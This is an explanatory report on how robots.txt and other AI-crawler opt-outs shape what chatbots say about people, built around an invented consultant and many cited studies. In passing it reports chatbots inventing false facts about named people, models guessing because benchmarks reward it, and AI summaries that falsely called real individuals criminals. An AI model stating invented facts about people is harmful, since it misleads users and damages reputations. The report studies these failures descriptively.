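# Opting out of AI crawling and the distortion of how AI systems represent people

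## How an AI system comes to describe a person

When someone asks a chatbot or an AI search engine about a person or an organisation, the system writes a short description based on text that its developer gathered for training, web pages that it looks up when asked, or both. Some of the most useful pages belong to sites whose operators do not want AI companies to have them. A site can ask AI crawlers (programs that fetch web pages for AI companies) to stay away, usually in a text file named robots.txt, or it can block them at the server. Either measure is an opt-out. An opt-out keeps a page from uses that the owner dislikes, but it may also leave the system to describe the owner from whatever other pages it can get.

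Nora Estwick, an invented example, advises small water utilities on buying equipment. Her personal site lists her work history, fees and past projects. A trade magazine once interviewed her, and a regional newspaper quoted her in an article about a pumping station. In a forum thread, an anonymous former client calls her a fraud. A utility manager who is considering her proposal asks a chatbot who she is. Estwick is the subject, the person an AI answer describes. Her site is a first-party page because she controls it, and the other pages are third-party sources because other people control them.

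### What a model keeps from training

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous number of documents, many from the web, by adjusting billions of internal numbers (the parameters) until the model predicts each next word well. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) compares this process to lossy compression, because the parameters keep only some of the information in the documents. They do not hold a searchable archive of the text. The "model memory" of Estwick is whatever a model can state about her from training alone, without looking anything up.

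Zucchet and colleagues studied how such memory forms by training small models on artificial biographies. Each invented person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers tested the models on freshly worded biographies so that repeating a memorised sentence would not help. The models first learned the overall statistics, such as how common each employer was. They then stalled, doing no better than the best possible guesses from those statistics alone. They began to connect particular facts to particular names only later, and the stall lasted longer when the data contained more people. As soon as the models could recall facts about people in the training data, they also began to make confident wrong predictions about people who were not in it. Commercial models are far larger and learn from messier text, so these phases may be less distinct in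 them.

There is a statistical reason to expect errors about obscure people even from a flawless training set. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the observation that producing valid statements is in a sense harder than recognising them. They then tie a model's error rate to how badly the same model would do at sorting valid statements from plausible errors:

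error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data. For a birthday the middle term is tiny, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and δ is usually small after the first stage of training. No pattern connects a name with a date, so a model that never saw the date cannot tell the valid statement from the errors, and the bound implies that it will make mistakes. A simpler rule follows for arbitrary facts like these. The share that a model gets wrong should be at least the share that appears exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Estwick's degree, which only her own site mentions, appears at most once, and an opt-out before training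 reduces that count to zero.

That rule applies to the model after the first stage of training. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, and can teach it to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn this poorly because most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing scores better. When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

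Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, declines to answer by default, but a competing internal signal for familiar names switches that default off. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declines one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". The signal can misfire when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, and the model then invents a plausible answer. Two press mentions could be just enough for a model to recognise Estwick's name without having anything else to draw on.

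Models tend to be more accurate about famous people. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), three models recalled the gender and age of public figures with more than 97% accuracy, and they recognised even the figures whose pages drew the fewest views. They also matched slightly misspelt names to the famous person. This is useful when someone makes a typo, but it could harm a private person whose name is one letter away from a celebrity's. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training data.

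### Looking her up

Most chatbots can also search the web, but they do not do so for every question. Anthropic's developer page *Web search tool* gives reasons for Claude to search, including information about specific people and organisations that might have changed, and reasons to answer directly, including established facts. Google says its Gemini models similarly analyse the prompt to determine whether a search would improve the answer. If the system skips the search, the manager's answer comes only from model memory.

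A search uses an index, a stored catalogue of pages that crawlers visited earlier, rather than the live web. The operator refreshes this index over time. Google's AI features use the same index as its ordinary search, and they can show a page only if it is in that index and eligible to appear with a snippet. ChatGPT sometimes also sends queries to outside search providers, so Estwick's site could be in one index and missing from another.

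AI systems seldom search with the user's exact words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a molecule named CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results and then send narrower queries. Google's model issues several related queries at once, which Google calls query fan-out. A question about a weedy lawn, for example, becomes separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. In Estwick's case, the system might add words that the manager didn't type. A search for her name plus "water consultant" would probably lead to her site and the magazine, while a search for her name plus "reviews" would lead to the forum. Because ChatGPT may also draw on saved facts about the user when it rewrites a question, two managers could set off different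 searches about her.

The search returns a list of candidate pages, which the system then has to cut down. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a component called a reranker scores the candidates for relevance and credibility, and a language model writes the answer from selected passages. Systems often rank individual passages rather than whole pages. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), which builds a complete AI search engine for experiments, splits documents into passages, scores each one separately against the query and gives only the best to the model. A forum post that gives Estwick's full name and a blunt verdict in two sentences might well rank above her own careful biography spread over four pages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends removing duplicates and preferring recent or specialist sources at this stage, and newer versions of Claude can write and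 run code that filters the results before the model reads them.

In the last step, the model writes the answer. In Anthropic's worked example, Claude is asked when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. It searches for "claude shannon birth date", receives a Wikipedia page and replies with a date, a place and a citation. This is a retrieval-augmented answer, which a model writes from pages found by a search made for that question. Shannon's birth is an easy case because one passage settles it. The passages retrieved for Estwick disagree, and the model has to fit them into a paragraph. The citations will not show the manager exactly how it did so, because *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* points to research in which systems visited pages without citing them and reflected the cited ones unevenly.

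A conventional results page would have shown her site and the thread side by side, each recognisable for what it was. Microsoft staff quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing On Search Indexing vs. Grounding Indexing* (2026) say that search indexing "was built to help humans decide what to read", whereas grounding, the industry's word for supplying a model with retrieved pages, "commits to an answer". Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, describe a move from choosing among sources to reading one answer "delivered in one voice". That answer can turn one anonymous poster's accusation into "some clients have accused her of fraud".

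An AI system also uses retrieved text only briefly. In its terms for a service that supplies such text, Microsoft defines grounding as temporary use for a single query and excludes training from the definition. Under terms like these, a page the system retrieves affects the answer to that query but does not change what the model learned in training.

The last route is the user-triggered fetch, in which the system requests a page during the conversation to answer the user. The manager might paste in the address of Estwick's site and ask for a summary. The system would then read the live site, so its summary could include a correction Estwick made an hour earlier.

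Her site can therefore enter at three points, and the large developers run a separate program for each.

| Point of entry | What happens to her site | OpenAI's program | Anthropic's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A crawler collects its text before training begins | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Search index | A crawler records it, and later searches may return it | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot |
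| User-triggered fetch | The system requests the page during a conversation | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User |

How long a decision to allow or block crawling lasts depends on the stage. *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) explains that blocking training crawlers affects only future training, because existing models keep what they have learned. A blocked page drops out of an index as the operator refreshes the index. When a system builds an answer from its index, it doesn't visit the site, so there is no crawler to block.

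### Forms of distortion

Here, distortion means a departure from an accurate and fairly balanced description of the subject. Balance is harder to judge than accuracy because it depends on proportion. If Estwick has completed forty projects and one client complained, an answer that spends half its length on the complaint is distorted even if every sentence in it is true. An answer that leaves out a complaint that a court upheld is also distorted.

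Omission means leaving information out. The chatbot might describe Estwick as a consultant whom a newspaper once quoted and leave out her fifteen years of work for utilities, because only her site lists it. Omission often occurs with substitution, which means using another source in place of one the system cannot read. The system cannot read Estwick's page of fees, so it gives a figure from the forum thread. Substitution does not always distort the answer. If the magazine had printed the same fees as her site, the system could have used it to give the manager the same information.

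Conflation occurs when an AI system attributes facts about someone else to the person it is describing. The Canadian Press, in *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), reported that a First Nation near Halifax cancelled a concert by MacIsaac after seeing a Google AI summary. The summary falsely said he had been convicted of sexual assault and other crimes. MacIsaac said that the material came from articles about another man with the same last name, and that Google had apologised. Conflation can also occur without a shared name. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that Microsoft's Copilot described the journalist Martin Bernklau as a confessed child abuser. Bernklau had covered the trials of child abusers, and the system apparently confused him with the accused.

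A fabricated statement has no source. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, and named three different universities. All three titles were wrong, as were the years (the correct year is 2001).

Unlike the rest, manipulation is intentional. Estwick's former client could repeat the accusation on five more forums under five names, hoping that a search will return it. Estwick could do the same with invented testimonials. Google says that its AI features can show what people write about products and services in blogs and forum discussions, but that its ranking and spam systems make inauthentic mentions less useful than they might seem.

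Several of these errors can occur even when every relevant page is open to every crawler. Nothing in the reporting on MacIsaac suggests that a blocked page contributed to the error. Blaming an opt-out for a distorted answer therefore requires a more specific argument.

### The claim as a chain

That argument has five links:

1. Subjects, or the reputable sites that write about them, opt out.
2. AI systems obey.
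3. Other pages take the place of the missing ones.
4. Those pages are worse.
5. The answer changes as a result.

Each step can fail even if the others occur. Estwick may never have opted out, and her site may be missing from the answer only because it ranks badly. Or she may have opted out, but a crawler ignored her robots.txt, or a developer had already trained a model on the site the year before. If her page is missing, the system may find nothing relevant and reply that it has no information about her, without another page replacing hers. If the magazine interview does replace her page, the manager may get a better account than the one Estwick wrote.

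The fifth link is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing the system's answer with the one it would have given with the page open, which nobody has seen. If the chatbot repeats the fraud accusation, the opt-out may not be the cause, since a search for her name plus "reviews" might have turned up the thread anyway. The uncertainties also compound. If each link held in four cases out of five, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold in about one case in three.

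The missing page may not be accurate either. Estwick wrote her site to win clients, so it will feature the projects that went well. If the former client is right about her, an ill-tempered forum thread may be the only honest account on the web, and letting the chatbot read her site could make its answer more favorable to her but less accurate.

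## How a site opts out, and what the opt-out does not reach

The first two links of the chain are that Estwick expresses her refusal in a form a crawler can read and that the company running the crawler acts on it. The usual form is robots.txt, a file at the top level of a site. It was originally meant to reduce the load that crawlers put on servers, according to Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, and compliance is voluntary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the format as a standard in 2022.

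### A robots.txt file, line by line

Estwick's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /clients/
```

The first two lines name the crawlers in the first group, which gather training text for OpenAI and Anthropic. "Disallow: /" is a request that they stay away from every page, because every address on the site begins with a slash after the domain name. "Allow: /press/" makes an exception for her press folder. When two rules match the same address, the longer path takes precedence, so the exception holds. In the second group, the asterisk stands for every crawler that has no group of its own. Those crawlers may read everything except the client folder.

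Small errors can make an opt-out file ineffective. Anthropic asks owners to repeat the rule on every subdomain, so a blog on its own subdomain needs its own file. Owners also can't make up their own wording. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's software ignores any line it does not recognise, so a line such as "No-AI-Training: yes" has no effect there.

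A deeper limitation is that the standard covers only crawling and gives sites no way to specify how a page may be used afterwards. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google made this point in an October 2026 video. Googlebot, Google's search crawler, might fetch Estwick's biography once, and Google could then use that copy to rank her site, train a model or write an answer. Some companies have worked around this by inventing names that belong to no crawler. For example, no program called Google-Extended visits sites, but Google checks for rules under that name to decide what it may do with pages its ordinary crawlers have collected.

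### Which rule closes which use

The names below are the ones that matter most for descriptions of people.

| Name in robots.txt | Use that a "Disallow" rule is meant to close | What stays possible |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Training OpenAI's models | ChatGPT's search answers |
| ClaudeBot | Training Anthropic's models | Claude's search answers |
| CCBot | Collection by Common Crawl, a web archive that AI developers use for training | Use of copies already in the archive |
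| Google-Extended | Training Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini app and Google's developer platform Vertex AI | AI Overviews and AI Mode in Google Search |
| OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT's search answers | A bare link to the site |
| Claude-SearchBot | Anthropic's search index | Page requests during a conversation |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity's search index | Other companies' indexes |
| Claude-User | Page requests during a conversation with Claude | Answers from a search index |
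| ChatGPT-User | None that OpenAI still promises | Page requests during a ChatGPT conversation |

Estwick can refuse training and still appear in search, because OpenAI treats its settings for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot as independent. If she allows both, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes. If she refuses only OAI-SearchBot, her site drops out of ChatGPT's search answers but may still appear as a navigational link, according to OpenAI documentation quoted by the marketing agency ICODA. The utility manager could then see a link to Estwick's site in an answer that includes nothing from her own account of her work.

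A chatbot can also draw on another company's search index. Fox notes that blocking Googlebot also blocks Brave, the search engine Claude uses. An owner who means to block only Google can therefore remove their site from Claude's results without writing a rule for any Anthropic crawler.

Robots.txt works poorly against fetches that users trigger. Until December 2025, OpenAI's documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the programs that site owners could control through the file. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported that the company then removed that wording, and the current page names only OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot. Fox finds that most user-triggered fetchers ignore robots.txt. Anthropic's stated policy is an exception. According to its documentation, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs*, disabling Claude-User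 stops Claude from retrieving a site's pages in response to a query.

A rule against GPTBot has no effect until the next model, perhaps a year away, but one against OAI-SearchBot could change what the manager reads this week, because OpenAI's search systems adjust to a changed robots.txt file in about 24 hours. The search rule therefore matters more to someone worried about how chatbots describe them now, although most of the public argument has been about training.

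### Answers built from an existing search index

Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining Google-Extended* that Google-Extended does not keep a page out of AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) or AI Mode (Google's conversational search). Both use the ordinary search index, so a site owner could always avoid them by leaving Google Search altogether, but few businesses can do without it.

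Google has since added a separate switch in Search Console, its free dashboard for site owners. It began testing the switch with some UK site owners in June 2026, and *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that everyone had it by 1 September. Sites are included by default. Owners who opt out could reach fewer people, since AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode has over a billion, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. An owner can set the switch for a whole domain or for one folder, so Estwick could withhold her page of fees and leave her work history available.

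Google's *Search generative AI control* explains that an excluded site stops supplying links and text to the AI features, usually within a few days, and that its position in ordinary results does not change. The control does not affect training, for which Google directs site owners to Google-Extended. Google also warns that "Content from other sites will still be available in those features" and that this content may look similar to the excluded site's. Substituting another site's recipe may be harmless, but the substitute for Estwick's account of a disputed contract could be the former client's version.

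In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose rules on it. The CMA set out the first such rule in its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 3 June 2026. Google must give publishers effective controls over both training and grounding, and must not rank a site lower in ordinary search for using them. It also must not get around a refusal by acquiring the withheld content from another source. Most of the requirement came into force on 3 December 2026, and Google has until 3 March 2027 to offer page-by-page control.

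The CMA defines a publisher as any party that makes content available on the web, so the term covers a one-woman consultancy as well as a newspaper. But Google's duties apply only to what it shows people in the UK, and the CMA's aim was commercial fairness. It wanted to help publishers such as news organisations negotiate content deals from a stronger position. The required controls do not make an answer about a person more accurate once that person's site is no longer used in it.

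Microsoft's existing control is a tag in the code of each page. Site owners once used its value "noarchive" to ask search engines not to show a stored copy. *Explaining noarchive* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google dropped the value in 2024, while Bing, Microsoft's search engine, now treats it as a request to keep the page out of Copilot and AI training. If a web designer added "noarchive" to Estwick's pages years ago to hide outdated copies, the tag now has the unintended effect of withholding her biography from Copilot.

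Microsoft is replacing the AI opt-out in its old tags with separate preferences for training and grounding. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* that site owners will be able to refuse either or both and remain eligible for Bing's ordinary results. The old tags lose their AI meaning on 1 March 2027, so the site of an owner who still relies on them after that will be open to both uses again.

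### The shared training signal

Listing every training crawler by name is tedious, and the list keeps growing. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a draft to the IETF that would replace the list with one group:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support the same day. The name on the first line is a "policy token", which no crawler uses as its own name. The draft adds no new commands to robots.txt, so owners can use the "Allow" and "Disallow" lines to exempt particular folders. In Kelley's example, a site owner refuses training on everything except the press kit.

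Rules addressed to all crawlers with an asterisk never apply to the token, so an owner who wrote "Disallow: /" under an asterisk in 2023 has expressed no preference under the new scheme. A group for the token doesn't block crawling, so specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* advises owners to keep their rules for individual companies.

Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027, and Google plans to do so in early 2027. OpenAI has said only "in the coming months", and Anthropic has started building support without giving a date. Rijo (2026) reports these timetables in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* and notes that the scope will also differ. Although the signal has "training" in its name, Google will treat it as it treats a Google-Extended rule, which covers grounding in Gemini as well as training. Estwick might add the two lines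 because she dislikes training, and then find that Gemini no longer uses her site when someone asks about her.

The signal has little legal or technical standing. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, and Cooper (2026) writes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that anyone can submit one and that people submit more than a thousand a year. The working group on AI preferences has not yet considered this draft, though the draft takes its definition of training from *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), which the group has adopted. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, expects that adoption by four such large companies could make the signal a de facto standard anyway. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds some pressure, because companies that sign it commit to following machine-readable preferences,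 but signing is voluntary.

Cooper's main complaint is that the two firms that dominate web search did not give owners an equally simple way to declare "search yes, training no", even though the working group had mostly agreed on a definition of search. The group is still arguing over grounding and other uses that occur when a model answers a question.

*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports other objections from publishers' representatives. Alex Springer of the publishers' coalition SPUR objects that the draft treats silence as permission. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive called the token "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to avoid buying text from outside scrapers or taking it from Common Crawl. Meta has not committed to the signal. Bannister's objection matters most for Estwick, because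 a developer could follow her rule when running its own crawler and still train on a copy of her biography that someone else collected.

### Blocking at the server

An owner who does not want to rely on goodwill can refuse crawlers' requests, which is called active blocking. The site's server, or the delivery network that passes its pages to visitors, identifies the source of each request and sends unwanted crawlers an error, a puzzle meant for humans or even a decoy page. The check may use the crawler's stated name, its network address or subtler traits of the software. Fox recommends active blocking as the only method that works for most user-triggered fetches.

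Active blocking can also stop more than the owner intended. Fox warns that choosing "Block" for AI training on Cloudflare, one of the largest delivery networks, also stops Googlebot, Bingbot and Apple's Applebot from crawling the site for search. The "Disallow AI Training" option refuses training but keeps the site in search. If Estwick picks "Block" because it sounds stronger, her site will fade from ordinary results, and from the AI answers that depend on them, as Google and Bing refresh their indexes, while the magazine interview and the forum thread remain.

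Sometimes a site's owner doesn't know that it blocks AI crawlers. Fox advises anyone investigating poor visibility to check for blocks set up by a hosting company, a content delivery network or another department, such as legal. From outside, these blocks look the same as a deliberate opt-out, so a researcher who finds a site closed to AI crawlers cannot infer that its owner wanted it closed.

Active blocking has gaps too. Liu and colleagues found that the blocking services they tested used incomplete lists of AI crawlers and could not stop AI training by Google, Meta or the data company Webz.io. A server cannot block Google-Extended because it sends no requests. The server can only refuse Googlebot, which means leaving Google search. Anthropic cautions that blocking its network addresses may not work as a lasting opt-out, because a crawler that cannot reach the site cannot read its robots.txt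 either. However, it says its crawlers will not try to get past puzzles such as CAPTCHAs.

### Which crawlers comply

The second step, that AI systems obey, can be tested for crawling. Liu and colleagues put restrictions on their own sites and watched which crawlers respected them. Of the 24 crawler names they studied, seven belonged to crawlers that complied: GPTBot, ChatGPT-User, ClaudeBot, CCBot, Amazonbot, Applebot and Meta-ExternalAgent. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, did not comply. The researchers could not test the other 16, either because the crawler never visited or because no crawler uses the name. PerplexityBot and OAI-SearchBot are among these 16, although both companies claim to respect the file.

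The researchers concluded from their wider tests that most large companies' crawlers comply with opt-outs, but most crawlers behind AI assistants do not. ChatGPT-User did comply when they tested it, but OpenAI changed its documentation afterwards, so the result may no longer hold.

More recently, the firm ScalePost, which Abu-Fadel cites, tracked about a billion requests from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI crawlers to more than 50 publisher properties over 30 days. Only 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt. Even such a small share is compatible with perfect compliance, because a crawler can read the file once and then fetch thousands of pages under its rules.

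Tests of this kind also record only whether a crawler fetched a page, not what the company did with it. Liu and colleagues note that a site owner can neither enforce nor verify a company's claim that it does not train on pages its search crawler collects. For the large developers, then, the evidence supports the second link fairly well for training crawlers, less well for search crawlers and poorly for user-triggered fetches.

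### People who cannot edit the file

All of this assumes that the site's owner has access to the settings. To test how realistic that is, Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists for UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers?*. They chose artists because artists have strong feelings about AI training and often run their own sites. Nearly 80% had already tried to keep their work out of training data, and 96% wanted a tool that would deter AI crawlers, yet 59% had never heard of robots.txt. As cruder protection, 60% had cut back on what they shared online, and 51% posted only low-resolution images.

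Knowing about robots.txt would not have helped most of them. The team also examined more than 1,100 artists' websites and found over three quarters of them on third-party platforms, most of which do not let customers change the file. Squarespace was the only one with a simple switch for AI crawlers, and just 17% of the artists who used Squarespace had turned it on. The researchers suspect that many did not know about it. The gap between 96% and 17% is too wide for sampling to explain, but it does not measure exactly how many artists wanted to opt out and had not, because the survey and the website count cover different artists.

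Estwick is probably in a worse position than these artists. A consultant has less reason to follow the dispute over AI training, and if she built her site on a similar platform, the platform decides which settings she gets. It may also choose which crawlers to block for her, and many of the platforms in the study told customers little or nothing about which ones they blocked. Her site could be blocking AI crawlers while she believes it allows them, or the reverse.

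Many people have no website of their own. The most accurate page about a nurse or a lecturer may be a staff profile, which the employer controls. If the employer's technical staff block AI crawlers from the whole site to save bandwidth, the block also covers the lecturer's profile, and the lecturer has no setting to exempt it.

### What no opt-out reaches

Robots.txt rules, tags and server blocks all apply to web addresses rather than to people, so three large areas remain outside Estwick's control.

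An opt-out does not reach existing models, which keep what they have learned, so it can preserve an old description as well as remove one. If OpenAI's crawler collected Estwick's site in 2024 and she closes it in 2026, a model from 2025 may go on giving her 2024 fees for as long as people use it. Her later corrections will not change what the model has learned, and a search block would also keep them out of the pages it retrieves.

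An opt-out also does not reach copies held elsewhere. In a 2024 workshop paper, OpenAI itself called robots.txt "an incomplete solution", because many creators do not control the sites where their content appears and because people quote, review and repost it elsewhere. Common Crawl keeps old snapshots, which Liu and colleagues used to reconstruct the history of robots.txt files across the web. A conference programme may reproduce Estwick's biography, and a business directory may hold an outdated version of it, but the operators of those pages set their own crawling rules.

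Estwick's opt-out does not cover what other people write about her. Only the forum's operator can opt out the thread that calls her a fraud. The trade magazine can also opt out its interview without asking her, and she would then lose a favourable third-party source. The CMA's ban on circumvention does not extend her opt-out to other people's writing. As worded, it prevents Google from obtaining a publisher's withheld content by another route, such as a scraped copy of Estwick's fees page. But a former client's own claim about what she charges is the client's content, so Google may use it.

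## Which sites block AI crawlers and which stay open

The magazine that interviewed Estwick, the newspaper that quoted her and the forum where a former client calls her a fraud all set their own crawling rules. If careful publishers block AI crawlers more often than careless ones do, the pages that AI systems can read about people like her will get worse on average, even if she never changes her own robots.txt. There is now good evidence of this difference among news sites, but researchers know much less about the other kinds of site that describe private people.

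### Reputable news and misinformation

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of reputable and misinformation sites. It takes both groups from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news outlets by hand for political bias and accuracy. The reputable group contained 3,369 sites with high marks for factual reporting and credibility. The misinformation group contained 710 sites with low marks on both, labelled as questionable or as conspiracy and pseudoscience.

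The team then compiled the names of 63 AI crawlers and fetched every site's robots.txt from servers in seven places, including Germany, Brazil and the United States, in case the file varied by region. They crawled each site three times and kept the most permissive valid file, so their results, if anything, understate blocking.

Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites disallowed at least one AI crawler from the entire site. The reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, compared with 0.77 for the misinformation sites. Across all working sites, including those without a robots.txt file, the shares that disallowed a crawler are about 58% and 7%. Sites without the file are more common in the misinformation group.

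In robots.txt files saved by the Internet Archive, 23% of reputable sites refused at least one AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot. That share rose to 50% four months later and nearly 60% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose from 4.6% to 9.2% over the whole period. Some publishers evidently follow the news about individual crawlers. In July 2024, a month after press reports that PerplexityBot was ignoring robots.txt, 26 sites, nearly all of them reputable, withdrew its partial access.

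Popular sites can afford staff to manage crawler access, so the gap might reflect popularity more than reliability. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the popularity ranks of the sites in each group that refused AI crawlers. The two groups looked alike down to about rank 10,000 and diverged after that, and the researchers concluded that popularity alone does not explain the difference. This check is fairly weak because it includes only 45 misinformation sites and does not compare blocking rates between equally popular sites. The team also inspected 14 very popular misinformation sites by hand and found that four refused at least one AI crawler, about three times the rate for misinformation sites overall. Popularity probably accounts for some of the gap, though 14 sites are too few to be conclusive.

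Business models may explain more of the difference between sites that block AI crawlers and sites that stay open, but the researchers leave that question to future work. A newspaper that sells subscriptions loses something when people can get its reporting free from a chatbot, whereas a site that exists to spread a message may gain when a chatbot repeats it. Liu and colleagues found popular right-wing misinformation sites among the few that explicitly allowed GPTBot.

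The contrast between reputable and misinformation sites nearly disappears for active blocking of ClaudeBot. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each homepage under their own crawler name, then as ClaudeBot and as Anthropic-AI (an older Anthropic name), and finally under their own name again. They discarded sites that responded differently to the first and last requests. Of the reputable sites, 24.8% refused ClaudeBot, compared with 25.6% of the misinformation sites. For Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%.

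Almost half of the reputable sites whose servers blocked both of Anthropic's crawler names had also disallowed both in robots.txt, compared with only one of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both. Blocking by hosting companies or delivery networks could explain the difference if it accounts for much of the blocking on misinformation sites, but the study did not test this. Either way, ClaudeBot cannot collect a page that the server does not send, so robots.txt files make misinformation sites look more open to it than they are. Whether the same is true for GPTBot is unclear, because the study tested only Anthropic's names.

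A second team, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), got almost the same robots.txt result a few months later in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. They found that 55.4% of outlets with high factual ratings blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those with mixed ratings and 3.7% of those with low ones. Both studies used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so any bias in those ratings would affect both.

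Their other measure avoids that problem by sorting about 15,200 web domains according to whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. Among domains with a politically mixed audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of strongly partisan domains on both the left and the right. In September 2022, before ChatGPT, about 3% of each group blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Partisanship is not the same as inaccuracy, but this suggests that the pattern is not just a product of one organisation's ratings.

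### The biggest news sites

Most of the largest British and American news sites now block some AI crawlers. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* examined the 50 most visited news sites in each country and found that 79% blocked at least one training crawler and 71% blocked at least one crawler that retrieves pages for chatbot answers. BuzzStream sells digital PR software to customers who want to know whether press coverage will reach chatbots.

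The 71% includes every site that refused at least one of the four crawlers. Two thirds of the sites refused Claude-Web, but Liu and colleagues found no documentation for that name, and it is not among the three that Anthropic now publishes. BuzzStream did not check Anthropic's current search and user-triggered crawlers. Fewer sites refused ChatGPT's crawlers, with 49% refusing its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, and 40% refusing ChatGPT-User. Only 17% refused Perplexity's user-triggered fetcher.

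Openness is also a poor guide to quality among big news outlets. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the seven big outlets that allowed all 11 crawlers included Fox News and GB News, but also The Independent and Politico. The BBC, The New York Times and the Associated Press blocked all 11.

Large publishers tend to treat AI training crawlers differently from search crawlers. *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, by FT Strategies, a consultancy that advises publishers, covers 70 of them in July 2026. Thirty-nine fully refused GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but 23 of those gave its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, at least some access. Sixteen fully refused OAI-SearchBot. All 70 gave Googlebot some access. If the newspaper that quoted Estwick follows this pattern, ChatGPT can still find its article when the utility manager asks about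 her.

### How blocking spread, and the move to refusal by default

The first wave of blocking came in late 2023. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) counted 578,000 websites that mentioned GPTBot by November of that year, although a mention can allow the crawler as well as block it. According to the Reuters Institute, 48% of the most used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI by the end of 2023, and half as many were blocking Google's AI crawler. The share blocking OpenAI ranged from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. A 2024 audit of training data led by the researcher Shayne Longpre found that robots.txt files restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a dataset filtered from Common Crawl, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note. Among the most actively maintained sources in C4, the share was 28%, according to 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real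 and Measurable*. Longpre noted that site owners blocked OpenAI far more than any other company, because they cannot keep up with hundreds of crawlers and leave less famous ones off their lists.

Some publishers have since stopped listing the bots they block, and instead block every bot by default except the few they name. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reports that Reuters and Time switched in May 2026, after The Atlantic in late 2025 and the magazine group People Inc. in early 2026. People Inc. went from blocking about 2,100 crawler names to more than 30,000. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reported the Journal's move on 24 November.

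The publishers' reasons are mainly commercial. Reuters executives told Digiday that the company's content has value, that access to it "must be earned", and that blocking bots pushes AI companies towards licensing talks. Sites that block bots by default can still let in the main chatbots. Reuters allows some of Google's bots and the ChatGPT bot that fetches pages at a user's request, and Time allows about 70 bots.

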